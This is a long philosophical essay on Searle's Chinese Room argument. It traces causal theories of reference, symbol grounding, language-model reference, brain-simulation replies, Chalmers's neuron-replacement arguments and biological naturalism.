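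But it is harder to say what is wrong with the causal route through the man. As long as he follows his rules, hamburgers make the arm move as reliably as they would with a processor in his place. His rulebook tells him what to do with H, whereas the hypnotist could just as easily have chosen a vision of an elephant. Fodor had a weak case in 1991 when he denied that the man implements the program, and he faces the same difficulty here. He needs a difference between the man and a processor other than the man's failure to understand.

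Searle replied with the example of egg foo yung, a Chinese-American omelette. However egg foo yung causes its symbol, either the man learns from this connection what the symbol means or he doesn't. If he doesn't, the connection has added nothing to his interpretation of the symbol. If he does, the connection matters only because it has produced a thought in him about egg foo yung. The explanation then relies on a thought that already has intentionality, so the theory no longer explains intentionality by symbols and causes alone.

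Fodor admitted he could not say which causal links are the right ones. Searle said he could, and that the right links are whichever ones are enough to produce intentional content in the agent.

Searle's dilemma assumes that causal links to the world produce content as a separate effect. A causal theorist can reply that having a thought about egg foo yung consists in standing in the right relations to it. Similarly, a woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a child, and no change inside her is needed. A supporter of the systems reply would also object that Searle looks for content only in the man. Still, his demand for an account of the right links is fair, because without a way to distinguish them from the wrong ones, we cannot tell whether the robot meets the theory's conditions.

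### Which causes count

Many things besides the hamburger cause H, including a cow, a butcher and a cook earlier in the chain, and the light, the camera and the grid of numbers later in it. A causal theory has to explain why H refers to the hamburger rather than to one of these.

Causal accounts of meaning also have trouble explaining errors. Suppose someone leaves a wax hamburger on the counter and the circuit prints H. If H refers to whatever causes it, then H means "hamburger or wax hamburger", and the robot has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because adding "or" to a symbol's meaning makes every apparent error a correct use. Sloman's definition of reference for memory addresses had the same defect, since a damaged wire changed what the address "20" referred to.

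Fodor later proposed a solution that he called asymmetric dependence. It uses two claims about what would have happened:

- If hamburgers did not cause H, wax hamburgers would not cause it either.
- If wax hamburgers did not cause H, hamburgers still would.

If both are true, the link from wax to H depends on the link from hamburgers to H, but not the reverse. H then refers to hamburgers, and an H caused by wax is an error.

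In *Covariance II*, the philosopher Robert Cummins questioned the second kind of claim using the example of mice and shrews, which look alike. Shrews might stop causing people to think "mouse" in two ways. They might no longer look like mice to people, in which case mice would still cause the thought. Or the look that the two animals share might no longer cause the thought, in which case mice would not cause it either. Fodor needs the first to be the smaller departure from how things actually are, since it requires only that people learn to tell the animals apart. Cummins was not persuaded, because shrews may simply look like mice to people.

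The robot's circuit raises the same difficulty. An engineer could stop the wax from triggering H by adding a sensor for the smell of cooked beef, and hamburgers would still trigger it. The engineer could instead make the circuit ignore round brown objects, but then nothing would trigger H. Fodor's test gives the right result only if the first change counts as the smaller one. *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols*, a review article, also finds a difficulty in the theory's assumption about which properties of things do the causing.

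These problems apply to brains as much as to computers. A wax hamburger can fool a person just as it can set off a circuit, and the person's thought also has a cow, a cook and a pattern of light among its causes. If people's thoughts are still about hamburgers, some principle must determine which cause a thought is about, and nobody has shown that this principle would apply only to living tissue.

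### Harnad's sensors

Harnad thought that Searle had refuted the view that thinking is only symbol manipulation, but that the Chinese Room argument did not work against a robot. He compared a purely symbolic machine to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every entry leads to nothing but more characters. The symbol grounding problem, as he called it, is how symbols could get meaning from anything except other symbols.

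In a 1990 paper, Harnad suggested a solution in which a system learns to sort what its sensors detect into categories and names the categories. It can then build other meanings from these names. A system that can pick out horses and stripes could learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise one the first time it saw one. Its word "zebra" would be connected to its sensors indirectly, through the words "horse" and "stripes".

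A sensor's link to the world doesn't depend on convention, unlike a numeral's link to a number. The mercury in a thermometer rises as the temperature rises, whereas people could have used any other mark for 20. Harnad called codes like the mercury's height nonsymbolic. He expected a mind to contain many of them, including internal copies that keep some of the shape of what the senses receive.

His argument for a robot's immunity to the Chinese Room turns on how much of the robot the man takes over. There are two possibilities:

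- The man handles only the symbols that pass between the camera and the motors. He is then doing only part of what the robot does, so his failure to see hamburgers is no evidence about the whole robot.
- The man also does the camera's work by looking at the kitchen himself. He is then doing everything the robot does, but he sees the hamburgers.

Neither case includes a person who does everything the robot does but fails to see what the robot is supposed to see. Searle therefore has no counterexample to the claim that a robot can perceive.

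Harnad's argument is strongest against Searle's answer to the systems reply, which was that the man could memorise the rulebook. If the system includes a camera, it has a part that the man cannot memorise. Harnad pointed out that a computer could replace the part of a heating system that decides when to turn on the furnace, but it could not replace the thermometer or the furnace, because calculation alone cannot sense temperature or produce heat.

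Searle could imagine a surgeon implanting the camera in the man, with its output appearing to him as a stream of numerals. The whole system would then be inside him again. But the argument would still depend on the principle that no part of a person can do what the person cannot, and Copeland's example of a patch of cortex that proves theorems makes that principle doubtful.

Harnad's argument blocks a disproof of the claim that the robot sees, but it does not establish that the robot sees anything. In the second case, the man sees the hamburgers because he already had a working visual system when he arrived, and it is not obvious that a camera can see. For positive evidence, Harnad relied on the Total Turing Test, in which a robot must act in the world as people do as well as converse like them. Searle would reject that test, as he rejected the original Turing Test.

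Harnad also doubted that any machine could pass the typed test unless it could also do most of what people do with their senses and limbs. He wrote in 1989 that if a mere program did pass, he would be almost evenly divided, and might reject the typed test in favour of the robotic one. Machines have since come much closer to passing. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it had been told to adopt a human persona. Five minutes is far short of the lifelong test that Harnad had in mind, but the result makes it harder to assume that fluent conversation requires a body.

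### Rooms with interruptions

The man in Searle's room receives all his papers, works through them and hands back an answer. Petters and Jung (2018), in *From the Chinese Room Argument to the Church-Turing Thesis*, observed that early computers worked this way but modern ones rarely do. An operating system may run for months without producing a final answer, and a self-driving car has to respond to whatever crosses the road. So they imagined versions of the room in which messages arrive at unexpected moments, several jobs run at once, and some messages change the English rules the man follows.

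Petters and Jung argued that such rooms fall outside the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns procedures that take a fixed input and return an output. They thought that without the thesis, Searle could not extend his result from Schank's program to all programs, and his conclusion would apply only to the room he described.

Penrose had given a different view of the environment in answering commentators on his book. He held that a Turing machine already allows for an environment, because the tape can supply whatever reaches the machine from outside. A little notation shows how far this goes. Let *m*ₜ be the contents of the man's notes when message *i*ₜ arrives, and let *o*ₜ be his reply. If R is his rulebook, then at each step

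(*m*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ) = R(*m*ₜ, *i*ₜ).

His tenth reply therefore depends only on his original notes and the first ten messages. A Turing machine given those ten messages on a tape in advance could compute the same reply. The same is true of any finite number of messages, even if some contain new rules, because the new rules become part of the notes.

Putting the messages on a tape does not explain where they come from. If the robot's movements affect what its camera records next, nobody can write the messages in advance without working out how the kitchen will respond. If a message depends on a truly random event, it is impossible to work out beforehand. So Petters and Jung are right that a program alone does not determine what an interactive machine will do. But this has little effect on the Chinese Room, because Searle extends his argument to all programs by claiming that a person could follow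 any set of formal rules. The man can follow rules about interruptions, and if the program needs a clock or random numbers, someone can give him a watch and some dice.

Petters and Jung admitted that the new information may be just as meaningless to the man as the old. They were more hopeful about rooms where he also studies his own work, looking for rules that tend to occur together or that signal the end of a task. They thought a kind of internal meaning could emerge from these patterns, and that people outside could help him connect it with the Chinese characters. They also suggested that keeping notes might lead him to understand the exchanges.

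The man in the room might learn Chinese this way, since people learn languages by noticing patterns and getting help. But he has a human brain, so if he does learn Chinese, Searle can attribute this to his brain. If he only fills in the notes that the rules prescribe, he may end up with accurate statistics about his rulebook without knowing that any of the symbols refer to hamburgers.

### Things no sensor can reach

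A camera can link the symbol H to hamburgers, but people also think about things that never appear in front of them. They wonder about the far side of the galaxy, argue about Napoleon and write stories about unicorns. In the second half of his 1985 paper, Sloman used cases like these to argue that meaning does not require direct contact.

Causal theories can handle some of these cases. Napoleon affected people who wrote about him, and their writings affect readers now. But no unicorn has ever caused anyone to say "unicorn", and the first child born in 2200 cannot have caused anything yet. Numbers are also a problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists logical and mathematical relations among the general objections to causal theories. A theorist can answer that people build such thoughts out of others, as Harnad's system builds "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". "Unicorn" would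 then combine "horse" and "horn", and "the first child born in 2200" would combine birth, order and time.

Sloman went further in his 1986 paper *Reference Without Causal Links*. He started from the internal meanings he had already defended, such as a computer's reference to its own memory locations. A machine can use these meanings in general statements, which then partly fix the meanings of the other symbols they contain. Suppose a machine with a million memory locations stores the sentence "There is a list with two million items." Nothing inside the machine could make this sentence true, so if it is about anything, it is about something outside the machine, even though the machine has no sensors.

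This explains how a machine could have the idea of a world beyond itself, but not how it could think about one particular thing in that world. The philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out in 1959 that a distant region of the universe might exactly duplicate our own. A description of Napoleon, however long, would then fit two men. People on Earth would still be talking about the one who lived on Earth, and this seems to be because they are causally connected to him. Descriptions therefore make it possible to think about things far beyond the senses, but they probably need a causal link somewhere to tie them to one world rather than another.

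This makes the robot reply easier to defend, since a robot wouldn't need separate contact with everything it could talk about. It also raises the possibility that a system with no camera could be linked to things through people who have seen them.

### Words learned from text

A language model trained only on text has never received a signal from a hamburger. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that such a system could not learn meaning, even in principle. They defined form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation

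M ⊆ E × I,

which pairs expressions, E, with the communicative intents, I, that people use them to express. Text contains expressions without the intents. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text has nothing from which to learn the pairing.

Bender and Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and after a long time it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but then the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how well it works, and later writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus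 could not help, because it has no idea what coconuts, sticks or bears are.

Current language models give sensible advice about bears, which counts against the expectation that such cases would expose a system without meaning. The comparison is not exact, though, because the octopus has heard only two people talk, while language models learn from an enormous amount of text, including a great deal about bears. Good advice also does not refute Bender and Koller's main claim, which is about what text contains, not how well a system could perform.

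Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reached a more favourable conclusion by drawing on Kripke and Putnam. Putnam had imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail does not depict Churchill, since he had no part in producing it. Mandelkern and Linzen argued that a language model differs from the ant because its inputs, though only text, have histories that lead back to the things the words are about. The model uses the name "Peano" because people do, and people use it because of Peano. That may be enough for the model's word to refer to him, just as it is for people who are wrong about everything else to do with him.

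Kripke added that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. A language model has learned to continue the practice of the people who wrote its training text, which has effects similar to those of such an intention. But it is an intention only if the model can have intentions at all, and that is close to the question the argument was meant to help decide. Steffen Koch (2025) also drew on Kripke's account in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* and concluded that language models can probably refer.

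Bender and Koller can accept much of this, because they were writing about what a system could learn, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen were writing about what its words refer to. The original Chinese Room illustrates the difference. The people outside are Chinese speakers, so the sign for "hamburger" on their slips already refers to hamburgers. If borrowing a word from people who use it is enough for reference, the sign may also refer to hamburgers on the slips the man hands back, even though he doesn't know that it does.

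### Training that selects for truth

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) considered a model's internal states as well as its words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they distinguished five meanings of "grounding", including connections with the senses and movement, relations among a system's own representations, and reference to things in the world. They thought the symbol grounding problem was about reference. Their solution combined causal links with the idea that a representation has a function, which it gets from a history of selection.

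A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped animals to survive. It can therefore fail to do what it is supposed to do. Similarly, suppose a pattern in a network carries information about hamburgers, and training strengthens the pattern because it leads to correct statements about hamburgers. Its function is then to keep track of hamburgers, and a wax hamburger that sets it off has caused an error. This gets around the disjunction problem without having to decide which imaginary change is smaller.

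Mollo and Millière thought that some language models meet these conditions, particularly those trained further on people's ratings of their answers. The ratings provide a standard outside the text, but the argument depends on what they reward. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training may select patterns for tracking what raters like to hear, and their function will then concern the raters and not the hamburgers. The argument is stronger when the score doesn't depend on opinion, as when a training procedure runs code the model has written to check whether it works.

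Other recent writers have doubted that borrowed links to the world are enough. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2025) held that language models still lack direct grounding in sensing and movement, and sought to explain their success by regularities that appear in language at a huge scale. Luciano Floridi and two colleagues (2025) argued that language models get around the symbol grounding problem instead of solving it. A person who learns the word "zebra" from a description has already seen horses and stripes, whereas a model trained only on text relies on other people's perception to connect any of its words to the world.

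### Cameras and tools

Many models now take pictures as well as text. A typical system divides a photograph into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers, which the network processes alongside the lists for words. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) describes a single internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern became active when the model was given text about the bridge in several languages, and when it was given a photograph of the bridge. The researchers had used only text to find the pattern.

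Two causal routes therefore connect the bridge to this pattern, one through people who wrote about the bridge and the other through light, a lens and a file of numbers. The second route does not need anyone to describe the bridge at the time, although people supplied the photographs and text from which the model learned.

Tools add links in the other direction. Suppose a model can get the temperature in Oslo from an instrument there, receives "12", and turns on a heater in the same place. The temperature has caused the symbol, which has in turn caused a change in Oslo. The model can check the instrument again in an hour and revise its earlier output. This is much closer to the robot in the kitchen than to the octopus, and it provides the kind of correction that Sloman's example of the damaged wire showed to be necessary.

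Mollo and Millière argued that neither extra senses nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. A machine gains no representations from a camera if it has no use for the numbers the camera sends, while a text-only model might have the right history for reference without a camera. Searle would go further and say that the man in the Chinese Room could do all the arithmetic for a photograph or a temperature in Oslo without knowing that a camera had recorded anything or that a room had become warmer.

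### The same program in a kitchen and a laboratory

Suppose engineers copy the robot's program onto a computer in a laboratory and feed it a recording of the numbers from the kitchen camera. Both machines run the same program on the same inputs. If causal theories are right, H refers to the hamburgers now on the kitchen counter when the robot runs the program, but at most to past hamburgers when the laboratory computer does. If the numbers come from a scene that somebody drew, there may be no actual hamburger involved. The program is the same in every case, so it does not determine what H refers to.

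This supports axiom 3 of Searle's derivation, that syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics, without appealing to the man's ignorance, and a supporter of the robot reply has to accept it. Embedding therefore can't refute the axiom. It could only show that Searle concluded too much from the axiom, since machines are never syntax by itself. Supporters can also object to his charge that they have conceded the argument. His later definitions of Strong AI required the right inputs and outputs as well as the right program. If the right inputs must come from hamburgers, embedding was part of the thesis from the start.

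Causal connections give more support to the qualified thesis, that running a program in the right way is enough for understanding. Its defenders need to say what the right way is without mentioning understanding or insisting on neurons. Requiring the program's symbols to be suitably linked to the things they are about would meet both conditions, if somebody could explain "suitably". It would also exclude a machine that answered questions about hamburgers after a freak electrical fault had written its program and data. But it wouldn't exclude the man in the robot, because the camera and motors link his symbols to hamburgers just as they would link a computer's. Defenders must therefore either find something wrong with the link through him, as Fodor tried to do, or say that the robot as a whole understands Chinese. Harnad has made the second reply easier to defend, because the man cannot make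 the camera and the kitchen part of himself by memorising them.

Embedding may also give a machine only reference. Harnad separated the question of how symbols can stand for things from the question of how anyone experiences them as meaningful, and he offered sensors and categories as an answer only to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that a sophisticated robot might have the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding any language. If Searle is right that only a conscious being can have intentionality, causal links without consciousness would give H a borrowed meaning at best. Someone who rejects that view could count the robot's ability to recognise hamburgers, answer questions about them and correct its mistakes as a modest kind of understanding.

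If somebody cut a window in the robot's chest, the man would see a hamburger each time H arrived and would soon know what H meant. The route from the hamburger through the camera to the slip of paper would not change. Searle would say that the man now has a conscious thought about hamburgers that the route never gave him. A causal theorist would say that H has gained new links to the man's eyes and to everything he already knew about hamburgers.

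## Simulation and the causal powers of the brain

The window in the robot's chest would help the man because his brain can turn the sight of a hamburger into a thought about hamburgers. Searle believed brains can do this because of their biology, and he called his view biological naturalism. On this view, processes in the brain cause understanding, which is as much a biological phenomenon as digestion.

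### Brains cause minds

In 1990 Searle added "Brains cause minds" to his derivation as a fourth axiom. He had already concluded that programs are not sufficient for minds, and he now drew three further conclusions:

- Anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains.
- An artificial brain would have to duplicate those powers, and it could not do so just by running a program.
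- Human brains do not produce minds solely by running a program.

"Equivalent" here refers only to the power to cause a mind. Searle explained that an electric engine needs at least the same power output as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, but it can work in a completely different way. He thought silicon chips or vacuum tubes might turn out to think, and he called whether only biological systems can do so "up for grabs". Ten years earlier, he had allowed that Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff. He compared this to the question of whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll.

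Cuda (1985) nevertheless took Searle to hold that a conscious organism must consist of "the proper material", with neurons as the obvious choice. Some of Searle's remarks suggest this reading. In 1980 he wrote that water pipes, or a computer built from toilet paper and pebbles, could not have intentionality because they are "the wrong kind of stuff". But he had no argument for this. If it is an empirical question whether a Martian's brain can think, then so is whether water pipes can. The Chinese Room could show at most that running a program would not be enough to make the pipes think.

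A supporter of Strong AI can accept the fourth axiom and the first of the new conclusions, and say that the brain's relevant causal power is the ability to run the right program. Searle's other two conclusions exclude this, but only because they rely on his earlier conclusion that programs are not enough for a mind. Biological naturalism is therefore Searle's account of where minds come from if the Chinese Room argument succeeds, rather than a separate argument against Strong AI.

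In a later summary that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Searle explained why he thought no program could include the missing causal powers. Saying that two things run the same program ignores what they are made of, so it leaves out whatever is specific to brains.

### Water pipes and a gymnasium

The brain simulator reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley and MIT, concerns a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads stories and answers questions about them. Defenders of the reply argue that if the machine running this program understands nothing, it is hard to see how the Chinese speaker could understand anything either, since the same things happen at her synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another.

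Searle thought this an odd thing for a supporter of Strong AI to say, because the appeal of Strong AI was that people could study the mind without studying the brain. He then replaced the man's slips of paper with water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When a question arrives, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and once he has turned them, the answer comes out at the far end. Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If anyone claimed that the man and the pipes together understand it, Searle would have the man do all the valve-turning in his imagination, as in his answer to the systems reply.

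According to Searle, the simulation copies the "formal structure" of the neuron firings but leaves out the brain's causal properties. But the pipes share some causal properties with the brain. Chalmers's criteria for implementing a program require the state of each connection to affect the others as it does in the brain, and the pipes meet this requirement as long as the man follows his instructions. The pipes lack the brain's chemistry. Searle's argument works only if understanding depends on that chemistry or on something else the pipes lack, and the only evidence the example provides for this is that the man still knows no Chinese.

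Searle's Chinese gym adapts the Chinese Room to neural networks, which the Churchlands thought were immune to his argument. In the gym, people who speak only English carry out the operations of a network's units and connections, and none of them understands the Chinese answers they produce. The Churchlands replied that a gym on the scale of a brain would need about 10¹⁴ people, more than 10,000 times the Earth's population. They suggested that a system of that size might have mental features that none of its members has, just as a brain has features that no neuron has.

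Searle admitted that this was possible but said it had "nothing to do with computation". One man working alone can carry out any computation that the gym can, so if the gym had a mind and the man's slips of paper did not, the program could not be the reason. This is consistent with Searle's thesis, but it concedes more than he had in 1980, when he called water pipes the wrong kind of stuff. He now allowed that an enormous crowd might have a mind, provided that the mind did not come from the program alone. Picturing the gym is then not enough to tell whether it understands Chinese, because we would first have to know which of a brain's properties produce understanding.

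### Storms and sums

Searle also argued, more briefly, that there is no more reason to think a computer simulation of understanding understands than to think a simulated five-alarm fire will burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm will leave everyone drenched. In 1990 he added that nobody can run a car on simulated petrol or digest a pizza with a simulated stomach. A model has some features of the thing it represents and leaves out the rest. He said that people who expect a model of thought to think confuse simulation with duplication.

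He blamed this confusion partly on dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical world. Supporters of Strong AI usually reject dualism, but Searle thought they were committed to a form of it because they treated the mind as independent of the brain's particular material. This charge is weak, because something can be independent of any particular material without being separate from the physical world. For example, people can play the same game of chess with wooden pieces, on a screen or by post.

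Chess also shows that the argument about storms does not apply to everything, because a program that simulates a chess player makes real moves and can win real games. Sloman's counterexample was calculation, because a simulated calculation is a calculation. If a computer simulates a clerk adding 48 and 57, it adds 8 and 7, writes down 5, carries 1, adds the tens and gets 105. Someone could use that total to pay a bill but could not use a simulated storm to water a field.

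Searle wrote that the difference between simulation and duplication matters as much for thinking about arithmetic as for feeling angst. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes weak AI as the view that a computer's apparent calculation is only "as-if calculation". Yet by Searle's own account, he and a computer can carry out the same algorithm for long division. If so, the computer really divides, though it may not be thinking about the numbers. Sloman's counterexample therefore works for working out a sum by the right steps, but leaves open whether a machine that does so is thinking about anything.

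Hauser, in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, argued that this distinction is harder to draw than it looks. His calculator, Cal, calculates, and calculating seems to be a kind of thinking, so Cal seems to think. Hauser rejected the objection that a thinker must be autonomous or conscious of itself, because such standards either disqualify people when they do similar sums or make it impossible to check whether anyone else meets them. Rapaport commented that calculators think in a weak sense but not in a strong one. Only the strong sense matters for the Chinese Room, since Searle was willing to say that doors "know" things metaphorically.

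A simulation of a process is a real instance of that process if the right steps, related in the right way, are enough for the process to occur, but not if the process also needs a physical product that the simulation lacks. Rain needs water and lactation needs milk, but addition needs only steps that lead reliably from two numbers to their sum. To decide whether understanding is more like addition or lactation, we need to know what makes something a case of understanding.

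If understanding a story about hamburgers consists in using information about hamburgers to draw inferences, answer questions and correct mistakes, then a simulation that did all this would understand the story, because its inferences would be real inferences. If understanding also requires a conscious state that only certain physical processes can produce, the simulation might lack that state, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Searle's comparison with storms assumes the second view, and a comparison with sums, which are real sums even when a computer does them, assumes the first, so neither comparison is evidence for the view it assumes.

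Searle recognized that people in AI treated simulated thinking as real thinking because they thought brains and computers both process information, while fires and rainstorms do not. He replied that "information processing" is ambiguous. If it includes knowing what the information means, as when a person thinks about an arithmetic problem, computers don't do it. If it means only taking something in, transforming it and putting something out, stomachs and hurricanes do it too. But the term also has a sense between these two. A chess program keeps a record of where the pieces are and uses it to choose a move, and a hurricane does nothing like this. Searle could deny that keeping and using such a record amounts to understanding, but the fact that hurricanes have inputs and outputs would not support that denial.

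### From neurons to slips of paper

In his commentary on Searle's 1980 article, Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's brain cells with chips that had the same inputs and outputs, which would change the brain's material but keep its organisation. He thought that, if Searle was right, the person would go on talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it.

Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, developed this kind of case into an argument that conscious experience depends on how a brain is organised and not on what it is made of. Suppose a surgeon replaces a woman's neurons one at a time. Each chip receives the same signals as the neuron it replaces and sends the same signals at the same times. The argument then has six steps:

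1. The woman's behaviour never changes, because each chip affects its neighbours exactly as the neuron did.
2. Suppose that once all her neurons are chips, she has no conscious experience.
3. Her experience must then have either vanished suddenly when the surgeon replaced a single neuron, or faded gradually.
4. It is implausible that it vanished suddenly, because one neuron among billions makes so little difference.
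5. If it faded, then at some stage she watches a basketball game and sees the bright red uniforms as a faint pink, but sincerely says that they are bright red. She is alert and rational, yet completely wrong about her own experience.
6. This is implausible too, so she probably still has conscious experience when all her neurons are chips.

Chalmers called this the fading qualia argument. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. His second argument was meant to show that the woman's experience would stay the same, not just continue in some form. Suppose she has a circuit of neurons and a matching circuit of chips, with a switch between them. The uniforms look red when she uses the neurons and blue when she uses the chips. If someone flipped the switch back and forth, the colours would change before her eyes, but she would not notice, because her brain's organisation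 would stay the same. Chalmers found this very hard to believe.

He then extended the series to the Chinese Room. This time the brain belongs to a Chinese speaker, and a tiny demon replaces each neuron, receiving its signals and passing on the right ones. One demon then takes over the work of two neighbouring demons, recording the state of each neuron on a slip of paper left where the neuron used to be. The demons keep merging until a single demon is rushing around the skull, reading and updating billions of slips. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so checking each slip a thousand times a second would require about 8.6 × 10¹³ checks per second.

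The result is very similar to Searle's room, with a demon in place of the man and rules that copy a brain. If no step in the series removes the Chinese speaker's experience, the system of slips has it too, even if the demon knows no Chinese, since no single neuron in the speaker's brain knew Chinese either.

The argument has a narrower scope than Strong AI. It is about consciousness, and it bears on understanding only if the two go together, as Searle thought they did. It also concerns a system that copies a particular brain neuron by neuron. SAM and language models are not such copies, so the argument does not support the claim that they are conscious. Chalmers meant his conclusion to hold under the actual laws of nature, so it supports only the version of Strong AI limited to those laws.

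### Where Searle could stop the series

Searle could object that a chip that reproduced only a neuron's firing would not affect the rest of the brain as the neuron did. Neurons also release and absorb chemicals, respond to hormones and change their connections. A chip that reproduced all of these effects might have the same causal powers, and then Searle could agree that a brain made of such chips has a mind. The argument works against him only if the chip reproduces everything that matters for the brain's organisation but leaves out something he thinks matters for consciousness.

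Searle could also accept the chips and object to the demon, because he had left open whether silicon can think. *Minds and Material Composition* describes a related case, in which someone cuts neurons off from their neighbours and a central controller makes each one fire at the right time. The neurons fire in the same pattern as before, but, like the bulbs in a theatre sign, they don't trigger one another. If a mind requires neurons to act on one another, this collection has no mind.

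Unlike the controller, the demon reads the slips before he changes them, so a change to one slip leads to changes in others. To exclude him, Searle would have to say that the slips must affect one another without a go-between. This resembles Fodor's reason for denying that the man in the room implements the program, which Searle called desperate. Searle could still say that a go-between can run a program but cannot sustain a mind. He would need evidence for this, and the demon's ignorance of Chinese is evidence only about the demon.

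In his 1992 book, Searle described several possible outcomes of the operation with chips. In one of them, the patient realises that he is going blind and tries to say so, but hears his own voice say, outside his control, that he sees a red object. Searle thought this was possible because a person's behaviour need not match his experience. Chalmers objected that the patient has a new thought, that he is going blind, although his neurons and chips are doing exactly what the neurons would have done. It would be strange if changing only the material, and nothing else about how the brain works, produced such an appropriate thought. Searle would do better to accept step 5 as Chalmers describes it, and say that a person could lose experience without noticing.

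One could also deny that experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen considers Chalmers's argument the strongest case for the view that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of, but thinks we can resist it if we make two assumptions. One is that the boundary between conscious and unconscious systems is vague, like the boundary between a heap of sand and a few grains. The other is that the neural activity behind an experience works as a whole, so replacing part of it does not simply remove part of the experience. If both are true, the series may include systems that are neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious, without a long stage in which a clearly conscious person misjudges a faint experience.

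Even if surgeons could perform the operation, it would not settle the dispute. The patient would say that everything looked the same, as both Searle and Chalmers would predict. We would need a theory of what produces experience to know whether to believe her.

### Looking for the powers

Searle offered no such theory, and critics complain that "causal powers" does not name any property that scientists could look for. He compared the brain's powers to an engine's, but engineers can measure an engine's power in kilowatts before anyone puts it in a car. Nobody has a comparable measure of the power to cause minds, and the only sign of it is that a mind is present. Saying that brains think because they have the power to cause thought is like saying that a sleeping pill works because it has the power to cause sleep. In the abstract of his 1980 article, Searle himself wrote that anything with a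 mind must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and he called this a trivial consequence of his view.

Penrose found Searle's position "tenable" but "not a very helpful one" for understanding why brains have mental qualities and computers do not. Unlike Searle, he denies that a computer could even simulate a conscious brain, because he thinks conscious thought depends on undiscovered physics at the border between the quantum and everyday scales.

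Searle could answer that neuroscientists have to find the right properties, and that not knowing them yet doesn't show that they don't exist. His example was thirst. Some kinds of thirst come from neurons firing in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, in response to a small molecule called angiotensin II. But this does not show which feature of the process matters. Angiotensin II signals to the brain that the body is short of fluid, and perhaps another molecule, or even a wire, could carry the same signal.

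Boden made a similar objection to Searle's comparison with photosynthesis. Biochemists know what photosynthesis produces and how chlorophyll helps to produce it, but nobody knows how the chemistry of neurons produces intentionality. Neuroscientists do understand how neurons do some jobs, such as how the membrane allows a neuron to pass on a signal, but other materials might also be able to do those jobs.

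Searle's Martians raise the same difficulty. To find out whether a Martian's brain had the right causal powers, scientists would need a description of those powers that applied to both Martian tissue and human neurons. A description of how the parts affect one another would be close to functionalism. Searle needs the description to include some physical property that both brains share and that a computer simulating either one might lack.

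The neuroscientist Anil Seth tried to identify such a property in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a 2025 article in the journal that had published Searle's. Seth wrote about consciousness rather than understanding, and proposed that consciousness depends on being alive. In his theory, the brain constantly predicts the causes of the signals it receives, including signals from the heart and elsewhere inside the body, and uses these predictions to keep the body alive. Seth thinks emotions and the basic feeling of being a living creature come from this process.

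Seth also argued that what a brain does is harder to separate from what it is made of than software is from hardware. A neuron must keep itself alive while it sends signals, and each activity affects the other. A chip that replaced it perfectly might therefore need something like a metabolism, which would block the replacement argument at the first chip. Seth concluded that conscious AI is unlikely to come from current methods, but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. He did not claim to have proved that computers can't be conscious.

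Seth's appeal to metabolism improves on "causal powers", because biologists can check whether something has a metabolism. But bacteria have one too, so metabolism alone is not enough for consciousness unless bacteria are conscious. A functionalist can also ask whether the chemistry matters or only the self-regulation it makes possible. Engineers could build a robot that predicted its own temperature and battery level, repaired its parts and permanently stopped working if this self-regulation failed. If such a robot could be conscious, consciousness would again depend on a kind of organisation; if not, Seth's defenders would have to explain what the chemistry adds.

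Even if life is necessary for understanding, it does not explain why the man in the room understands English but not Chinese. Searle asked what he had in the English case that he lacked in the Chinese case, and answered by appealing to his biological structure. But he has the same living brain in both cases. A Chinese speaker's neurons have the same chemistry as his but different connections, shaped by her experience. So understanding Chinese depends at least partly on how the brain is organised, whether or not the same organisation would be enough in another material.
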